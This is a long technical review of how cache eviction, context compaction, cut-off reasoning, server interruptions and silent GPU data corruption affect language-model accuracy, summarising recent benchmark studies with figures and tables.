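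Evicting tokens from the cache during reasoning has lowered accuracy on competition mathematics. *Back from the Future* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B on 90 AIME problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The model solved 50% with a full cache and between 14% and 37% with a cache of 4,096 tokens, depending on the eviction method. Even with the full cache, the model ran out of tokens before giving an answer on 46% of the problems. Frequent evictions made it harder for the model to finish its reasoning, so a larger token limit might change how much accuracy is lost.

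Ai and colleagues used a much smaller cache, which kept 256 tokens by default. Qwen3-8B solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems with a full cache, 8 with SnapKV and 2 with StreamingLLM.

The main experiment tested whether a correct answer still came with valid reasoning. The model first wrote its full reasoning with an intact cache. The software then evicted most of the cache entries for that reasoning, and the model wrote its final solution from what remained. Another model judged whether each solution was sound, and agreed with a human reviewer on 94.6% of 400 outputs. On the AIME problems, the best eviction methods preserved many correct answers, but most of these came with invalid or incomplete derivations. Accuracy fell sharply when the answer depended on one exact passage in a text of 32,000 tokens.

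In this design, the cache can easily keep the answer but lose the argument, because the reasoning has usually stated the answer before eviction begins. A model that reasons with a reduced cache throughout cannot rely on an answer already stated, and in those runs all eight of SnapKV's correct answers had sound reasoning. However, SnapKV made the model more likely to change its answer in these runs when Ai and colleagues inserted a false statement of the answer into the reasoning. The model kept its original answer 30% of the time with SnapKV, compared with 91% with a full cache.

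Keeping less precise cache entries for every token worked much better than keeping exact entries for only a few. In the experiment with pre-written reasoning, KIVI's 2-bit cache quantisation stayed close to the full cache on all measures. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for long chains of thought. Its method, BreadthKV, stores more tokens at lower precision. Across 18 test settings, it scored 18.1 points higher than a competing method, VaSE, which used 1.5 times as much cache memory over the course of an answer.

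### Replacing the history with a summary

Most agent software compacts a nearly full context by having the model summarise its own work. Salle and colleagues tested this in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. They used three benchmarks:

- **PaperBench** requires an agent to write code that reproduces a machine-learning paper. They used 3 of its 20 papers.
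- **ProgramBench** requires it to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. They used two programs.
- **PostTrainBench** gives it ten hours to improve a small language model. They used two models and three target tests.

The researchers forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose window holds 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. Its ProgramBench score stayed about the same, and the PostTrainBench scores of all the models varied too much to be informative. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely used enough context to trigger compaction.

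Models summarise their context more often when the threshold is lower. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its context an average of 28 times per run at 160,000 tokens, compared with 2 times at 260,000. But GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times per run at the lowest threshold without a clear loss, so the number of summaries cannot be the whole explanation. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows may have had more practice continuing from them. Their data cannot separate these explanations. In some of the runs with the most compactions, the agent also spent much of its time repeating the same tests, so an agent's difficulties may cause frequent compaction as well as result from it.

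The experiment found no measurable effect, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because each PaperBench score is based on only about six runs, two for each of three papers. The thresholds also covered only 16% to 38% of the larger windows, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent waits until a million-token window is nearly full.

Salle and colleagues then compared four alternatives with ordinary summaries, all at the 160,000-token threshold. The table shows the changes in PaperBench scores.

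| Alternative | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also delete old tool outputs | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Also save the full history to a file | No clear change | No clear change | 0.38 to about 0.24 |
| Delete old reasoning before summarising | No clear change | 0.59 to 0.43 | No clear change |
| Have the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | No clear change | 0.59 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.18 |

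None of the alternatives clearly improved on ordinary summaries in any benchmark. The result for the saved history is the most surprising, because the summary included the location of a complete copy of everything the agent had lost. Either the summaries already contained what the agents needed, or the agents made poor use of the copy. The results also show that a method can be safe for one model and harmful for another.

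### Twelve models as summarisers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without compaction: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. For each task, they stopped a successful run at 25%, 50% or 75% completion, and one of twelve models summarised the history to about 10% of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary three times, with the files restored to their state at that point. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had taken.

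On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). With 200 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the best score is clearly different from the worst but not from the second best.

The shortfall from 100% probably overstates the harm from compaction. A task that the agent normally solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing the three initial runs, yet the agent would fail it 20% of the time even without compaction. The limit on actions also stops some runs that would have succeeded with a few more steps.

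The compression was also unusually severe for such short histories. The software repairs averaged 8,800 tokens in total, easily short enough for any current context window. At the 25% point, the history averaged 2,300 tokens and the summary only about 230. Salle and colleagues, by contrast, did not compact until at least 160,000 tokens had accumulated. *CompAct-Bench* is therefore better for comparing models as summarisers than for estimating how often compaction ruins a task in ordinary use.

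Its analysis of failed runs shows how a bad summary causes failure. When a summary omitted something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work, which could use up its remaining actions. Other summaries presented a guess as fact. This error was more common in runs that ended early with a failure (57%) than in those that ran out of actions (46%).

### Checking a summary before using it

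A summary is difficult to check in advance because its quality depends on what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds out some of what the agent will need by letting it continue for a few steps with the full context while another process writes the summary. A judge, usually the same model, then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary below 7 out of 10, the system repairs it before the agent switches to it.

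In one example, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary instead included an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. With the full context, the agent would next have left the second file alone and started testing. Such distortions were rare, and about 90% of the failures came from omissions.

The check can only catch errors that affect the agent's behaviour soon after the summary. In web searches, 97% of the errors first appeared in the next step. In software repairs, 60% appeared in the next step and 88% within three, while the agent completed an average of 3.7 steps before the summary was ready. An error involving a fact that the agent does not need for a long time, such as the one about cents, could go unnoticed.

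Chen, Pan and colleagues tested the system with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B. The system raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons with ordinary compaction, by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. With Qwen3.5-9B and a threshold of 6,000 tokens, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.0% to 30.8%. Tasks also took 11% to 40% less time because the agent no longer waited for each summary.

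Continuing to work during compaction saved time, but without the judge, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary compaction. The judge rejected only 5% to 9% of summaries in software repair tasks, but each task involves several summaries. If an agent compacts five times and the judge rejects 7% of summaries, about 30% of tasks (1 − 0.93⁵) have at least one summary repaired, which is enough to allow a gain of this size. Smaller judges worked nearly as well. The experiments used compaction thresholds as low as 4,000 tokens, so the gains may be smaller for systems that compact less often.

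### Whether saved files make compaction look safe

Salle and colleagues argue that current benchmarks overstate how well compaction works, because the goal stays the same throughout and the agent can recover most of what a summary omits by reading its own progress files on disk. *CompAct-Bench* directly tests the claim about files. In the software repair tasks, Chen, Chen and colleagues also deleted the history without a summary and let the agent continue from either its saved files or the original ones.

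| Point of interruption | Web search, with summary | Software, with summary | Software, saved files only | Software, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

At the 75% point, the saved files alone raised the success rate from 15.6% to 71.9%, and a summary added another 14 percentage points. At the 25% point, agents with a summary did no better than agents with only the files. Web-search tasks leave little on disk, and their success rate fell as the history to be summarised grew longer. Each row covers only about 30 tasks of each kind, but the difference between the two kinds is large and appeared with most of the twelve summarisers.

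*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) compared Qwen3.5-4B with a 128,000-token context and no compaction against the same model with 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions. Before any extra training, compaction lowered scores by 8.5 points on web searches and 4.0 on software repairs. A smaller loss on software is what one would expect if files help, because only the software agent had files to fall back on. But after both versions were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks, compaction lowered scores more on software repairs (8.7 points) than on web searches (5.6).

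Jiang and colleagues reduced both losses by also training the model to act after a summary as it would have acted with the full history, which left gaps of 1.0 point on searches and 4.4 points on software. A model can therefore learn to write and use better summaries. Saved files do not guarantee that coding will lose less performance than search.

The type of information matters as well as where it is stored, because a summary can preserve a few key facts but can hardly preserve thousands of separate details. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which a GPT-5 agent used compaction on two tasks with long inputs. It scored 70.5 on a search benchmark, where a few passages contain the answer, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

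The other part of the argument, that a fixed goal makes compaction easier, has less support. In *CompAct-Bench* and *RECAP*, the agent always receives the original task again after compaction, and none of the benchmarks has a user who changes the requirements halfway through. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries omitted 6% of the features users had asked for and larger shares of their instructions about how to work. But they did not measure whether these omissions changed the finished software.

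## Experiments that stop a model before it has finished reasoning

Stopping generation early prevents a model from finishing its reasoning, whereas dropping old messages removes text that the model has already received. A model stopped early either gives no answer or has to answer from an unfinished chain of thought. Researchers can study answers from unfinished chains with little compute, because they can cut one recorded chain at many points and compare the resulting answers.

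### Cutting a recorded chain of thought

Researchers usually let a model solve each problem without interruption and save its full chain of thought. They then keep only the first part, add a marker that closes the reasoning, and have the model write a final answer. They repeat this, cutting at different points, to plot accuracy against the amount of reasoning kept.

In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept only the first 10% to 60% of each reasoning chain. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose steadily as they kept more. Cutting reasoning short can lower accuracy more on benchmarks where reasoning helps more. Switching reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 83.2% to 94.6% on MATH-500 and from 21.3% to 71.6% on AIME problems.

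Researchers can cut a chain of thought at a fraction of its length or after a fixed number of tokens. A cut at 30% removes the same share of every chain, which makes short and long chains comparable, but operators couldn't apply it because they don't know a chain's length until it ends. A cut at 1,000 tokens works like a real token budget, leaving short chains intact and sometimes removing most of a long one.

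### Hard stops, requests to hurry and late updates

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues cut models' chains of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their length, on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench (*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, 2026). The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, all with public weights. After the cut, the researchers forced the model to answer at once, asked it to hurry, or gave it new information about the problem.

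Accuracy was generally higher when the hard stop came later, with a few exceptions for Magistral. When Wu and colleagues grouped AIME problems by the length of the full chain, hard stops had almost no effect on the shortest group for the three main models. They lowered accuracy in the middle groups and did little further harm in the longest, where the models often failed even without a stop.

When stopped early, the model sometimes continued reasoning in its final answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On hard problems, this could make the answer up to ten times longer than usual. In one programming task, the model filled its code with comments in which it proposed a rule, tested it on the sample input, rejected it and tried again. A plot of accuracy against reasoning tokens therefore understates the computation behind an early answer.

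A stricter version of the hard stop made the model begin with the answer in a fixed format. In mathematics, this tended to shorten responses but lowered accuracy. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. Asked for Caroline's age and forced to answer immediately, Qwen3-1.7B gave 12. It then wrote out the steps and got the correct answer, 24. A forced answer can thus reflect only what the model has already worked out, even when the remaining steps are easy.

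A request to hurry did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Some models ended their reasoning almost immediately after the request, which Wu and colleagues call panic. They counted a run as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining context before ending its reasoning. This rule agreed with human judgement in 45 of 50 cases. The table shows how often panic occurred with GPT-OSS-20B.

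| Point of the request | Panic on AIME | Panic on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

In one of these runs, GPT-OSS had to find the probability that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that the player has won something. The lottery has 210 possible draws, of which 115 win a prize, including one that wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. GPT-OSS had already counted the 115 draws when the request arrived. In its final answer it correctly wrote 1/210 and 115/210, but then gave their ratio as 1/105, an error that a brief check would probably have caught.

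Neither a larger model nor shorter reasoning prevented panic. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of runs, compared with 30.7% for the 20-billion-parameter version. With Chain of Draft, which makes a model write very terse steps, the panic rate of Qwen3-8B on AIME rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

Accuracy fell most, by up to 60%, when models received new information partway through their reasoning. Wu and colleagues altered each mathematics problem, then restored the original version through an update inserted at different points between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning. In one altered problem, two sides of a triangle are 10 units long, the third is a prime number, and the model has to find the smallest possible perimeter, which is 22. The update changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third and asks for the largest perimeter, which is 31. Late updates reduced accuracy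 the most.

When updates came at the 30% point, roughly 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. The model treated the update as possibly wrong and continued with the old version of the problem, despite instructions to expect updates. GPT-OSS-20B did this much less than the other models. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of 50 cases.

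The update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where a user's message would not normally be, which may have made the model more likely to doubt it. Adding a sentence in the model's voice to confirm that the update came from the user removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500, but only part of it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. With this sentence, finishing the interrupted chain usually took fewer tokens than starting again. The sentence does not help a model judge updates, since it could also be added to a false one.

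These experiments need access to the reasoning while the model is writing it, so Wu and colleagues could not run them properly on commercial models. As a substitute, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's hidden reasoning and had it write its steps in the visible answer. All three problems also appeared in this mode, but the model was much weaker than in normal use.

### Accuracy under a token budget

A token budget divides the chains of thought into those that finish and those that the limit cuts off. Let F(b) be the share that finish within b tokens, a the accuracy of the finished chains, and t the accuracy of the cut ones. Finished chains with a correct answer make up F(b) · a of all problems, and cut chains with a correct answer make up (1 − F(b)) · t. Together they give

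accuracy(b) = F(b) · a + (1 − F(b)) · t

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, with a budget of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Only 37.4% of the reasoning chains finished within the budget. Finished chains were correct 99.0% of the time and cut chains 31.8%, so overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%.

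The same model scored 93.1% within the same budget when it did not reason first, and used 152 tokens on average. To match that, with a and t unchanged, the share of finished chains would have to reach

F = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) ≈ 0.91

so reasoning pays off only when the budget is large enough for about nine chains in ten. The table shows how the comparison changes with the budget, the model and the difficulty of the problems.

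| Model and benchmark | Budget in tokens | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 512 | 18.4% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 4,096 | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 54.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.0% | 68.6% |

The larger model did worse at 512 tokens because it wrote longer chains, and only 0.7% of them finished. Anything else that lengthens reasoning, such as coarse quantisation in some models, lowers F(b) in the same way. A few hundred tokens is a very tight budget for a reasoning model, so the largest gaps in the table reflect a badly chosen setting more than ordinary use.

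The accuracy of cut chains also depends on how the software finds an answer in them. If a chain contains no marked answer, Nie and colleagues take the last number in the text. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a chain that stops after "half of 48 is 24" would count as answering 24, when the correct answer is 72. They also state that accuracy at 512 tokens would fall below 6% without this method. This does not fit their other figures, since 37.4% of chains finish and 99.0% of those are correct, which alone gives an accuracy of 37%.

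### Why accuracy can fall among unfinished chains

Some plots show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that this can happen even if no answer gets worse, so the fall alone doesn't prove that more thinking hurts. Suppose four chains are running, and three would give a correct answer if stopped now. If two of the correct chains then finish, one correct and one wrong chain remain. Accuracy among the unfinished chains has dropped from 75% to 50%, although every answer is the same as before.

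Reasoning chains for easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the chains still running later belong to harder problems. To separate this selection effect from real changes in the answers, Zhou and colleagues split the change in accuracy between two points into two parts. The first compares the same chains at both points and counts how many answers became right or wrong. The second is the change caused by finished chains leaving the group.

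They tested this mainly on the harder MATH-500 problems with two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Every 512 tokens, the software copied the chain, ended the copy's reasoning and allowed it at most 48 tokens for an answer, which left little room for further reasoning. The original chain continued undisturbed. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. The chains that were still running improved by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points because other chains finished and left the group. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 20.0 points and the loss 24.4.

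The same pattern appeared in four other models, on a set of olympiad problems and at several levels of precision. The pattern is less certain for very long reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the estimated improvement within chains was 7.9 points, but the margin of error included a small decline.

A model can still lose a correct answer by continuing to reason. Zhou and colleagues found 379 stopping points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered correctly, and let it continue from each one four times. All four continuations kept the correct answer in 348 cases, but accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy started at 100%, so it could not rise, and the result leaves out chains that go from a wrong answer to a right one.

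Early stopping could therefore improve accuracy only slightly. Stopping each chain at its best point, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. None of the practical stopping rules that Zhou and colleagues replayed improved accuracy while saving tokens.

An interruption can also come just after a mistake that the model would have corrected. At 90 of the correct points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a remark claiming that the reasoning contained an error and giving a wrong number as the answer. When they forced an answer immediately, it was correct 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue, it finished correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the remark. The tendency to return to the original problem protected the model from a false claim here, but a similar tendency caused errors in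 the experiments with genuine updates.

Selection also affects the values in the budget formula. Finished chains were right 99.0% of the time on GSM8K partly because they belonged to easier problems, so more tokens would not necessarily make the cut chains as accurate. As the budget grows, chains for harder problems also finish, and both a and t can change. The formula is exact at a given budget, but predicting results at another budget requires measuring or estimating all three quantities again.

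### Answering from an unfinished chain

A chain of reasoning that is cut short often contains useful work, even if its last number is not the answer. Nie and colleagues took 106 of the harder MATH-500 problems. Qwen3-8B ran out of tokens on all of them when limited to 1,024. Reading an answer directly from the cut text gave 10.4% accuracy. When they passed the text back to the same model, with reasoning switched off and up to 256 extra tokens for the answer, accuracy rose to 35.8%. So reserving part of the token budget for the answer is a simple way to reduce the harm from a cap.

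Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, had a different model give the answer. They recorded the reasoning chains of seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and set a limit of 1,500 tokens. If a chain finished within the limit, they kept its answer. Otherwise, either the original model had to answer from the cut chain, or another model chose an option after reading the question and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the cut chain. The main second model was TypeSafe AI's Jev, which scores a fixed list of options in one pass and writes no text.

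| Who answers when the budget runs out | Accuracy with a 1,500-token budget | Accuracy with no reasoning at all |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Jev | 75.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing an option | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing an answer | 72.5% | 55.2% |

With no limit on their reasoning, the reasoning models averaged 76.9%, so Jev recovered about four of the five points lost to the cut. On the questions whose chains were cut, it scored 8.6 points higher than the original models. However, the right-hand column suggests that much of this gain came from Jev's own ability to answer the questions. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, read the same cut chains and scored only about one point higher than the original models.

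Unfinished reasoning can also mislead a model that reads it. After reading text from the first 10% of a chain, Jev changed 6.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, the early text gave no net benefit, while text from the end of the full chain raised Jev's accuracy by 10.9 points. The difficult parts of those questions seem to come late in the reasoning, where stopping early is most likely to remove them.

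A second model of this kind needs a list of possible answers, which is not available for a proof or a program. Wang and colleagues also replayed saved text instead of interrupting a live system, so their estimate that Jev's answers cost about a third as much as full reasoning has not been tested in live use.

### Planned caps and real interruptions

In all these experiments, researchers choose where to stop the model's reasoning, keep everything before that point and ask the model for an answer. A planned token budget can work the same way, but real interruptions often do not.

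| Event | What ends or pauses generation | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The output reaches the limit in the request | All text up to the limit |
| Timeout | The application stops waiting | Any text it has already received |
| Pre-emption | A busy server frees memory for other requests | The saved tokens, and sometimes the KV cache |
| Lost server | A chip, machine or connection fails | Whatever another machine has stored |

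After a crash or a timeout, nothing prompts the model for a final answer. The user may get an error, a fragment or, if the application tries again, an entirely new answer. The accuracy curves from hard stops therefore don't apply directly. If the reasoning was hidden, the application may have received none of it, leaving nothing to pass to a second model.

Like token budgets, server failures affect long answers more, because there is more time for a failure to occur. If the chance of a failure were one in a million per token, failures would interrupt about 0.1% of answers with 1,000 tokens and 2% of those with 20,000. Hard problems need longer chains of reasoning, so even failures unrelated to the question would interrupt answers to hard problems more often.

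Failures of this kind occur in practice, but the available figures do not include a rate per answer. *GhostServe* (2026) notes that one failed device can halt a model that runs across many chips. It cites a Microsoft study of 156 severe incidents, in which about 60% of failures arose in the software that runs the model, including cache errors, memory leaks and crashes. Gan (2026) notes in *Concordia* that a GPU failure can make a long-running agent lose minutes to hours of work.

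### Resuming from saved tokens or a saved cache

*Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) describes two ways a server can continue an interrupted answer. The server can discard the KV cache and later rebuild it from the saved tokens, or copy the cache to ordinary memory and load it back. Either way, the request may have to wait for space, and the server may interrupt it again after only a few new tokens. The system in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) prepares for lost servers by saving new cache entries continuously while the model generates. The paper also tests rebuilding the cache after a failure. A second machine runs prefill on the prompt plus everything generated so far, which restores the cache in parallel instead of token by token.

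In exact arithmetic, both methods would give the same answer as an uninterrupted run. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains why for a saved cache. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values do not depend on anything that comes later. If the server stores and reloads them unchanged, the next token receives the same scores as it would have without the interruption. The guarantee holds for greedy decoding on the same model, provided the chip performs every operation repeatably.

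On real chips, a rebuilt cache can differ slightly from the lost one because prefill processes many tokens at once instead of one by one, which can change the order of addition. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a related comparison for Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. Decoding with a cache matched a full recomputation exactly during prefill, but only to within BF16 rounding during decode.

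In a long chain, such a difference has many chances to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing. An answer with 10,000 tokens left to write would then have a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of diverging from the uninterrupted text. If the server samples its tokens, it would also have to restore the state of its random number generator to reproduce the same text.

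Resuming from a rebuilt cache may change the text and individual answers, but it should leave average accuracy about the same because the rebuilt cache is just as valid as the original. Resuming should therefore harm accuracy far less than forcing an answer from an incomplete chain.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether this holds for long reasoning. Work on recovery systems focuses on speed. Tarragon, for example, generated 1,147 tokens per second while continuously saving its cache, essentially the same rate as without saving. A direct test would interrupt a reasoning model at random points in thousands of long chains, resume each one, and compare how often the final answer changes with how often it differs between two uninterrupted runs.

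## Records of faulty hardware in large clusters, and how the faults are caught

The fault-injection experiments measured how much harm a fault does once it occurs. Evidence on how often real chips corrupt a computation comes from companies that train large models. A single training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for months.

### How often corruption occurs

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training runs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, with a detection system called AEGIS. Over 35 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent data corruption and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. The average rate was therefore

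35,000,000 / 18 ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs reaches 1.9 million GPU-hours in about 194 hours, so it would have an incident roughly every eight days.

Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the period and only five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs, which is plausible, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time even if the rate were constant. The true total may be higher than 18, because AEGIS does not check every operation. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

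*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta as attributing six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a failure every 2.78 hours in the same run, on 16,000 GPUs, with about 1.4% of failures due to silent corruption. The two accounts agree, since a failure every 2.78 hours gives about 466 failures in 54 days, and 1.4% of 466 is 6.5. Six interruptions in 54 days is one every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

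Meta's figure counts only corruption that interrupted training. At ByteDance, 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, or one per 11.7 million GPU-hours. Meta's rate was more than three times as high by this measure, but the comparison is based on only three incidents at ByteDance and six at Meta, and the companies may have screened their GPUs and classified failures differently. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models on its own chips, and the Meta and ByteDance figures are consistent with that rate in a very large training run.

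### A study of 23 defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed tests based on real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training runs.

Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after around a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late failures to ageing. According to the manufacturer's analysis, repeated heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Some of these GPUs fail so rarely that they may have been defective long before anyone noticed. But once a GPU began to fail, its error rate usually rose, which supports the ageing explanation.

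Some GPUs failed only during particular operations. The first known error occurred in an ordinary matrix multiplication on four of the 23 GPUs, in a mixture-of-experts operation on four others, and in attention on three. On the remaining 12, it occurred in one of six other kinds of operation.

Whether a faulty GPU made errors also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues used several formats to test four GPUs with matrix-multiplication faults. One made errors only in 32-bit floating point and one only in 64-bit. The other two made errors in both, as well as in 8-bit integers and a reduced-precision format called TF32. All four worked correctly in BF16 and FP16, the usual formats for language models. However, Lei and colleagues found another GPU that miscalculated matrix products with BF16 inputs.

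The values in a calculation can determine whether it fails. One GPU made errors in 32-bit matrix products only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Lei and colleagues found similar behaviour when they repeated one matrix product 920,000 times on a GPU. The correct value of one entry was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

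Ordinary hardware monitoring did not reveal the faults. Zheng and colleagues found no unusual temperatures, clock speeds or counts of corrected memory errors in the defective GPUs. They also state that the corruption in their cases did not come from protected memory. Lei and colleagues, however, found one case in which a bit flipped in a GPU's memory without triggering the error-correcting code.

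### Why defective devices break the assumption of independent faults

At ByteDance, the same GPUs failed repeatedly, so an error on one GPU helped predict where the next would occur. For every incident that AEGIS detected, Lei and colleagues could reproduce the error on the GPU responsible, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the workload that had exposed each fault, errors occurred in anywhere from 0.000001% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the fault.

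Suppose a fleet of 1,000 GPUs corrupts one token in a million on average, and each answer has 10,000 tokens. If the faults are spread evenly over the fleet, about 1% of answers contain a fault, usually just one. If a single defective GPU causes all of them, it corrupts one token in a thousand, and only the 0.1% of answers it generates contain faults, with an average of ten each.

Experiments that inject one fault per answer may therefore underestimate the harm to a user whose question reaches a defective GPU. Repeating the question on the same GPU is also a poor check, because the error can recur, whereas a different GPU is much less likely to produce it.

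### What corruption does to training

In each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the loss. An error in one step can affect later steps, because they all start from the altered weights.

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from production after they failed tests for silent corruption. They paired each machine with a healthy one and ran identical training on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation, so any difference in the results had to come from the hardware.

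On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention component were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. The effect on the gradients was small, with the error never exceeding 5.1% of the gradient's size when Ma and colleagues reset the weights to the correct values after every step.

Without these resets, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones, although the loss stayed almost identical. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, after which its weights quickly began to drift. Most machines drifted at similar rates despite very different error rates. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption mainly triggers the drift. Once two runs differ slightly, ordinary training drives them further apart. Corruption that causes drift has therefore changed the model, but hasn't necessarily made it worse.

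To measure quality, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and most of those trained on faulty machines scored within a point of that. On one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model scored zero. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training, and their models recovered.

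Models with similar accuracy could still give different answers to many questions. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the model from the healthy machine scored 37.2%. A model from one faulty machine scored 36.4% but answered 38% of the questions differently from the healthy machine's model. But changing the order of the training data on a healthy machine altered 57% of the answers. Apart from the one ruined model, corruption was no more disruptive than this ordinary source of randomness.

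By injecting faults, researchers can control when and where corruption occurs. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits inside the matrix-multiplication instructions of a single GPU as it trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Faults in the backward pass did by far the most harm because they directly corrupted the weight updates. The table shows how the frequency of faults in one sensitive operation affected the smallest model after 1,000 steps.

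| Frequency of faults | Loss on test data |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training recovered from occasional faults but not from constant ones. As a stress test, the experiment used injection rates deliberately higher than the fault rates in real clusters, so its results do not predict how training would fare there.

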